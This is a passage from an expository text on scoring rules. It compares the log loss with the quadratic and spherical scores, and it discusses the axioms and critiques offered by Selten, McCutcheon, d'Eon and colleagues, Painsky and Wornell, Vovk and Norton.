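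The exponential in the definition fixes the scale of the loss. When P₀ is a fair coin and P₁ is a coin with a 75% chance of heads, the log loss gives an average of 1 and the quadratic loss gives 0.995, but doubling these losses raises the averages to 1.25 and 1.20. Polson and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that every other strictly proper loss gives an average below 1.

Evidence with an average below 1 still satisfies Ville's inequality, but Polson and colleagues call it practically uninformative because its expected value shrinks towards zero when P₀ is true. That judgement is too harsh in their example with the fair coin and the 75% coin. If the 75% coin is the true one, the logarithm of the quadratic evidence grows by 0.125 per toss on average, compared with 0.131 for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the quadratic evidence takes about 24 tosses to reach 20 instead of 23.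 If the fair coin is the true one, the likelihood ratio also shrinks towards zero in almost every series, typically faster than the quadratic evidence. Its average stays at 1 only because it becomes very large in rare series.

For yes-or-no questions, the uniqueness result also depends largely on the choice to convert losses with an exponential. The quadratic loss on such a question is s = 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so 1 − √(s/2) recovers p. If we use this conversion instead of exp(−s), the quadratic loss gives the likelihood ratio, whose average is exactly 1.

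With three or more outcomes, the quadratic loss still fails if we switch to another continuous one-to-one conversion. The argument about coefficients shows that, under any such conversion, the converted loss must be proportional to the probability assigned to the actual outcome, with a factor that may depend on that outcome. The loss is then local, and since it is also proper, it must be logarithmic.

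## Axioms that lead to other scores

The quadratic and spherical scores also have uniqueness theorems, and one recent set of axioms excludes both scores and the log loss. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score other than the log loss is local, and the theorems for other scores differ in which axioms replace locality.

### Neutrality and the quadratic score

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, published in 1998, the economist Reinhard Selten gave four axioms:

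- **Symmetry:** Renumbering the possible outcomes does not change the score.
- **Elongational invariance:** Adding an outcome to the list and giving it probability zero does not change the score.
- **Incentive compatibility:** The score is strictly proper.
- **Neutrality:** Reporting p when q is true raises the expected loss by as much as reporting q when p is true.

The log loss satisfies the first three of Selten's axioms. He justifies the fourth on grounds of fairness. Suppose one of two theories is right but we don't know which. The extra expected loss of the wrong theory measures how far it is from the truth, and Selten thinks this distance should be the same whichever theory is wrong. Savage had used the same condition for yes-or-no questions.

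If losses are finite, a short argument shows why neutrality leads to the quadratic score. E(p; q) is the expected loss of reporting p when q is true, and H(q) = E(q; q) is the expected loss of an honest report.

1. Neutrality means that E(p; q) − H(q) = E(q; p) − H(p), so E(p; q) + H(p) = E(q; p) + H(q).
2. An expected loss is a plain average weighted by the true probabilities. For a fixed p, the left side is therefore linear in q, apart from a constant. For a fixed q, the right side is linear in p in the same way. The two sides are equal, so both statements hold for the same quantity.
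3. When q = p, this quantity is 2H(p). Something that is linear in each of two arguments becomes quadratic when the arguments are equal, so H is a quadratic function of the probabilities.
4. By symmetry, H treats all outcomes alike. Since probabilities sum to one, the only possibility is H(p) = k − c Σ p(y)². Strict propriety makes c positive, and elongational invariance makes c and k the same for any number of outcomes.
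5. Substituting H back into step 1 gives the quadratic loss, up to scale and an added constant.

Step 2 uses the same linearity step as the theorem about local scores. Without symmetry, other quadratic functions H are possible. One of them leads to a loss that compares cumulative probabilities, such as the probability that the temperature is at most 20 degrees, and so penalizes near misses less than large errors.

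The table shows the extra expected loss from confusing two forecasts used earlier, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).

| Loss | First is true, second reported | Second is true, first reported |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Spherical | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Log | 0.105 | 0.092 |

### A different neutrality for the spherical score

Jose (2009) characterises the spherical score axiomatically in *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule*. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* that this characterisation also relies on a neutrality axiom, though a different one from Selten's.

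A neutrality condition can single out the spherical score if it compares expected scores by their ratio instead of their difference. Written as a reward, the score is q(y)/√S, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities in the forecast. In the example, someone who reports the second forecast when the first is true expects a reward of 0.650, which is 95.8% of the 0.678 they could expect from reporting honestly, the best possible reward. In the opposite case they expect 0.781, which is also 95.8% of the best possible 0.815.

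Now require this percentage to be the same in both directions for every pair of forecasts. Write V(p; q) for the expected reward of reporting p when q is true, and G(q) for the reward of honesty, which we take to be positive. The condition is then

V(p; q) G(p) = V(q; p) G(q).

As before, the left side is linear in q and the right side is linear in p, so this time G² is quadratic. With symmetry, G(p)² = a Σ p(y)² + b. If the reward is zero whenever the forecast gave the actual outcome zero probability, then b = 0 and the reward is the spherical score up to scale.

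A percentage makes sense only if the score has a natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward keeps the spherical score strictly proper and doesn't change any ranking, but the two percentages become 98.3% and 98.1%. Selten's condition on differences doesn't depend on where the zero is set, which makes it easier to defend than the condition on ratios.

### Is neutrality fair?

The log loss treats two theories equally in one sense. Whichever is true, the chance that the false one ends up with k times the true one's likelihood is at most 1/k. The expected difference in loss can still depend on which theory is true, and there can be a good reason for that. Suppose one theory says that a coin always lands heads and another says that it is fair. If the coin is fair, a single tail refutes the first theory. If it always lands heads, no toss refutes the second, and each toss only doubles the odds against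 it. The quadratic loss gives the false theory the same expected excess loss, 0.5, in both cases.

McCutcheon argues against neutrality without using probabilities near zero. Suppose frost and fog are independent, with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. Forecaster M gives frost a probability of 1/2, and forecaster N gives fog a probability of 1/4. The true and forecast probabilities are swapped between the two cases, so neutrality makes the forecasters' excess losses equal. Each forecaster then adds a correct forecast of the other event, and we score both events as one question with four possible answers.

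| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Excess quadratic loss, one event | 8/64 | 8/64 |
| Excess quadratic loss, both events | 4/64 | 5/64 |
| Expected quadratic loss, both events | 48/64 | 49/64 |
| Excess log loss, one event | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Excess log loss, both events | 0.131 | 0.144 |

Perfect forecasts of both events would still have an expected quadratic loss of 44/64. McCutcheon regards any expected loss above this as gratuitous inaccuracy, and objects that adding a correct and independent forecast should not increase it for either forecaster, let alone by different amounts.

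McCutcheon halves the quadratic loss for yes-or-no questions. If we use the same definition throughout, the excess falls for both forecasters. Adding a correct forecast multiplies the excess by the sum of that forecast's squared probabilities, which is 1/2 for fog and 5/8 for frost. Adding correct forecasts of ten fair coin tosses would divide the excess by 1,024.

This example shows that neutrality is incompatible with another requirement, that a correct forecast of an unrelated event should leave the excess loss unchanged. It doesn't contradict neutrality itself, because the two forecasters' errors are no longer mirror images once they forecast both events. A supporter of the quadratic loss can avoid the problem by scoring the events separately, as in the example of rain in two cities, and both excesses then stay at 8/64. That reply is sufficient for someone running a contest but poor for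 Selten, who wanted to measure how far a theory is from the truth. A theory doesn't get closer to the truth about frost by also covering coin tosses.

### Zero and tiny probabilities

Selten had two further objections to the log loss. First, a theory has an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a very improbable event that then happens, which makes this mistake "an unforgivable sin". Second, the log loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Selten calls a score hypersensitive if reporting one forecast when another is true can raise the expected loss without limit, even when the two forecasts are arbitrarily close and neither contains a zero.

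McCutcheon accepts the infinite loss as fair. Someone who really believed an event had zero probability would bet against it at any odds, and would keep betting and losing after it had happened, perhaps believing the growing debt was a hallucination. An infinite loss is also easy to avoid, since even an outcome forecast at one in a trillion has a loss of only about 40 bits.

This is convincing for forecasters who choose their own numbers and mean them literally. In practice, a zero may only mean "very unlikely". Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, examined 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. It rained after several forecasts of zero, so the log loss was infinite. They then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula fitted to January data.

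| | Wrong calls, rain predicted from 35% | Quadratic loss (squared error) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 8.98% | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Adjusted forecasts | 9.01% | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The forecasts scored about as well on the other two measures before the adjustment as after it. The infinite loss correctly indicated an easily repaired fault, but it did not measure the quality of the other forecasts.

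McCutcheon discusses sensitivity in two cases. In the first, a few outcomes are likely and one is very unlikely. Suppose a tossed coin has a chance of 10⁻⁵ of landing on its edge or otherwise giving no result. A forecaster who puts this chance at 10⁻¹⁰ has an excess expected loss of only 0.0001, and one who puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰ has an excess of 0.001. The excess becomes large only for absurd forecasts. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster must report about 10⁻⁴³⁷ to raise the expected loss by 10.

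In the second case, every outcome has a tiny probability, as with the complete results of a knockout tournament. Selten says theory usually offers no good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. McCutcheon replies that in this case there often is a good reason, because the forecaster can calculate the tiny probability by multiplying sensible forecasts for the individual matches.

The second reply is sound. The first concerns expected losses, but Selten wanted to compare theories on actual data. Suppose two theories give nearly identical forecasts, except that the first gives a rare outcome a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the second gives it 10⁻¹⁰. If the outcome occurs once in 100,000 cases, the first theory's likelihood is about 37,000 times as high. This could outweigh a small but steady advantage of the second theory in all the other cases.

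Whether that is a fault depends on what the probabilities mean. An insurer who covers a million-dollar loss should charge at least $10 if the probability is 10⁻⁵ and a hundredth of a cent if it is 10⁻¹⁰. That difference matters to the insurer but barely affects the quadratic loss. Selten's objection is strong when a theorist filled in the smaller number only because the list of outcomes needed one, since an arbitrary choice then decides the comparison under the log loss.

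### Axioms for models of human behaviour

Theories in behavioural game theory often assign zero probability to some actions, though nobody takes these zeros literally. For example, a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, gives zero probability to many actions that some participants in experiments choose. d'Eon and colleagues propose five axioms for evaluating such models when many people have faced the same choice. The loss compares the model's predicted frequency for each action with the observed frequency.

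In the table, one list of frequencies is "closer" to a target than another if, for every action, its frequency is between the other list's and the target's or equal to one of them, and for at least one action it is closer to the target's.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sample Pareto-alignment | A prediction closer to the observed frequencies has a lower loss. |
| Distributional Pareto-alignment | A prediction closer to the true probabilities has a lower expected loss. |
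| Empirical distribution sufficiency | The loss depends only on the observed frequencies, not on the number or order of observations. |
| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | For a fixed prediction and number of observations, data closer to the prediction give a lower loss. |
| Zero minimum | A prediction that matches the observed frequencies has a loss of zero. |

The first two axioms extend propriety to imperfect predictions. d'Eon and colleagues want this because interpretable models with few parameters can seldom match the truth exactly. For the same reason, they reject the standard argument for likelihood, which assumes that one of the candidate models generated the data. The second axiom also excludes the mean absolute error. If two-thirds of people defect in a game and ten people take part in an experiment, predicting 70% has a lower expected absolute error than predicting the true rate.

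Their examples against the log loss start with a model that predicts 60% defection.

- If 6 of 10 participants defect, the model fits perfectly and its total log loss is 6.73. If 12 of 20 defect, it fits equally well but its loss is 13.46.
- Averaging removes this problem, and the loss is 0.673 in both cases. But if 9 of 10 participants defect, the average falls to 0.551, although the prediction is now wrong.
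- Subtracting the entropy of the observed frequencies turns the average log loss into a relative entropy, which is 0 for the perfect fit and 0.226 when 9 of 10 defect. But it is still infinite if anyone chooses an action that the model ruled out. Suppose 1, 19 and 80 of 100 participants choose three actions. The predictions (0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) both have an infinite loss, although the first is nearly right.

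The quadratic loss also fails the second of these tests, falling from 0.48 to 0.36 when 9 of 10 defect. d'Eon and colleagues prove that every score averaged over single observations violates counterfactual Pareto-regularity. Such an average is linear in the observed frequencies, so it is lowest when everyone chooses the action with the lowest loss. They recommend the squared error between predicted and observed frequencies, which meets all five axioms. In the last example, it is 0.0002 for the good prediction and 1.30 for the bad one.

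The first two complaints concern how to report a loss, not which model is better. Dividing by the number of observations changes only the scale, and subtracting the entropy of the data changes only the free term. d'Eon and colleagues make the same point about the quadratic loss, since the difference in quadratic loss between two models always equals the difference in their squared error. They also think scores for single observations are often a good choice for training models.

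That leaves the complaint about zeros. The recommended family of losses starts from a convex function b and adds up, over all actions,

b(observed) − b(predicted) − (observed − predicted) × b′(predicted).

Taking b(x) = x² gives the squared error, and b(x) = x log x gives the relative entropy. d'Eon and colleagues exclude the relative entropy because the slope of x log x is unbounded near zero. But their proof only requires the slope to be bounded over the range of the predictions, so the relative entropy meets all five axioms if every model gives every action at least some fixed positive probability.

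Another member of the family, b(x) = (x + δ) log(x + δ), amounts to adding a small δ to every predicted and observed frequency. With δ = 0.001, the two predictions that ruled out the first action have losses of 0.017 and 5.07. The axioms therefore don't favour the squared error over a slightly softened log loss. However, someone has to choose δ for the softened loss. D'Eon and colleagues object similarly to adjusting the models' predictions, because this adds a parameter and no longer tests the original model.

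The axioms apply less well to a conditional model when each input appears only once in the data. The observed frequencies are then 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for all others, so the squared error is the quadratic loss and the relative entropy is the log loss. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms about reporting are not well motivated when there is only one observation, as in forecasting whether it will rain or snow on a particular day.

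### How the log loss bounds other losses

Two arguments support the log loss without using locality, additivity or neutrality. Both concern what a low log loss guarantees about other losses, mainly for yes-or-no questions. They can be explained using the function w(x) = −x f′(x) from the discussion of local scores, where f(x) is the loss when the forecast gave probability x to what happened.

| Loss | w(x) | Bounded above? | Stays above some positive number? |
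|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | yes | yes |
| Quadratic, (1 − x)² | 2x(1 − x) | yes | no |
| Spherical | x(1 − x)/(x² + (1 − x)²)^(3/2) | yes | no |
| Log plus quadratic | 1 + 2x(1 − x) | yes | yes |
| Boosting, 2√((1 − x)/x) | 1/√(x(1 − x)) | no | yes |

Painsky and Wornell consider a forecaster whose users care about different losses. They prove that, for each loss in a broad class, the regret (the extra expected loss from reporting q when p is true) is at most a constant times the relative entropy. Each loss in the class must be strictly proper, convex in the forecast and three times continuously differentiable. A perfect forecast must have zero loss, and mistakes about events that cannot happen must not add to the expected loss.

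The proof compares how fast regrets grow as the report q moves away from p. The rate is w(q)|q − p|/[q(1 − q)], and w is 1 for the log loss, whose regret is the relative entropy. If another loss has a w that never exceeds C, its regret grows at most C times as fast as the relative entropy, so it is never more than C times as large. If the loss is convex, w never exceeds twice its value at 1/2, which gives C = 1 for the quadratic loss (1 − x)². For example, if an event has probability 0.65 and the forecast is 0.8, the quadratic regret is 0.0225 and the relative entropy is 0.061. The spherical loss isn't convex, but its w is at most 0.71, so the same argument applies.

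Quadratic regret places no upper bound on relative entropy. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.01%, the quadratic regret is about 0.0001 but the relative entropy is 0.036. If the forecast is zero, the quadratic regret is still about 0.0001 but the relative entropy is infinite. A forecast close to the truth under the log loss is therefore also close under the other losses, but the converse does not hold.

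For questions with more than two outcomes, Painsky and Wornell prove similar bounds under extra conditions. One version covers regrets that are sums of convex terms, one for each outcome. It implies that relative entropy is at least half the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts.

These bounds are useful only when the relative entropy is small. If all the available models are poor, the one with the lowest log loss may be far from the best under the loss a user cares about. Someone who knows that loss should use it directly.

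Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares losses over an endless sequence of yes-or-no questions, each with its own input. A forecasting program is optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds that of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time by more than a constant. Vovk proves that a program optimal under the log loss is also optimal under every other computable, proper and mixable loss. Mixability is a strong form of convexity, needed for the ideal strategy's loss to exist as a benchmark. For smooth losses, it means that w is bounded above.

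The converse fails for the quadratic and spherical losses. For example, a learning model might initially treat every bias of a coin as equally likely. If the coin always lands tails, the model gives heads a probability of 1/(t + 1) on toss t. The sum of the squares of these probabilities stays below 0.65, so the model is optimal for this sequence under the quadratic loss. But its total log loss after T tosses is log(T + 1), which grows without limit, while a program that always gives tails a probability of 1 has zero loss.

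Vovk concludes that the log loss is the most selective and should be preferred. Yet the model's total log loss after a million tosses is only 13.8, and someone who shares Selten's view may see nothing wrong with forecasting a probability of one in a million instead of zero. Vovk also proves that the difference between smooth losses disappears if all forecasts must stay between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The log loss is therefore more selective because of the sensitivity near zero that Selten objects to.

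The theorem also doesn't single out the log loss. Optimality under any smooth loss in Vovk's class carries over in the same way if its w stays above some positive number, as it does for the sum of the log loss and the quadratic loss. The boosting loss, named after a method of combining simple classifiers, penalizes probabilities near zero more heavily than the log loss does. At a probability of 0.0001 it is 200, compared with 9.2 for the log loss. Small regret under the log loss therefore does not guarantee small regret under the boosting loss. Vovk's theorem excludes the boosting loss because it isn't mixable, and Painsky and Wornell's excludes it because it isn't convex.

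### Do the axioms already contain the conclusion?

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton criticises the argument, made by Pettigrew and others, that accuracy requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. He replies that the choice of score already determines the conclusion. Replacing the squares in the quadratic loss with a power of 2.01 or 1.99 makes the argument fail.

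An earlier version of the chapter, *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (2017), gives a more extreme example. With fourth powers and 28 possible outcomes, the best equal degrees of belief are 1/4 each, which add up to 7. Norton thinks restricting the argument to strictly proper scores doesn't help, because these scores favour probabilities by design. Under them, someone with beliefs of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores best by reporting 0.6 and 0.4.

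Norton accepts that proper scores are harmless where everyone already takes the forecasts to be probabilities. A conditional model's forecasts are probabilities by definition, so the specific objection doesn't apply to the derivations of the log loss. The general objection is that any valid proof must have premises at least as strong as its conclusion. Since this is true of every theorem, it isn't enough to discredit one. A premise is suspect only if nobody would accept it without already wanting the conclusion.

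The sensitivity to small changes is also less damaging than it sounds. With three outcomes and a power of 2.01, the best equal degrees of belief add up to 1.005, so a slightly different score leads to slightly different beliefs. Additivity behaves similarly. If we replace f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) with

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) + 0.01 f(p) f(q),

one solution has a loss of 1.62 at a probability of 0.2, compared with 1.61 for the log loss. An exact result needs an exact premise, but someone who accepts additivity only approximately still gets something close to the log loss, except at extremely small probabilities.

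Norton's suspicion applies to some axioms more than others. He argues that one of Joyce's conditions for measuring accuracy, which requires symmetry between two equally inaccurate sets of beliefs, selects the quadratic score from the power rules and has no evident independent justification. Selten's neutrality axiom leads to the quadratic score almost as directly, but it has an independent motivation, the wish to treat two rival theories alike.

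There is less reason to suspect that locality and propriety were chosen to produce the logarithm. Shuford and colleagues adopted both axioms to design an exam score and were disappointed when the result was logarithmic, so they can hardly have chosen the axioms for that result. Additivity along the chain rule is easier to suspect, because logarithms turn products into sums. People who combine losses of the form 1 − p by the rule x + y − xy already get consistent totals, so they need a separate reason to want totals that add.
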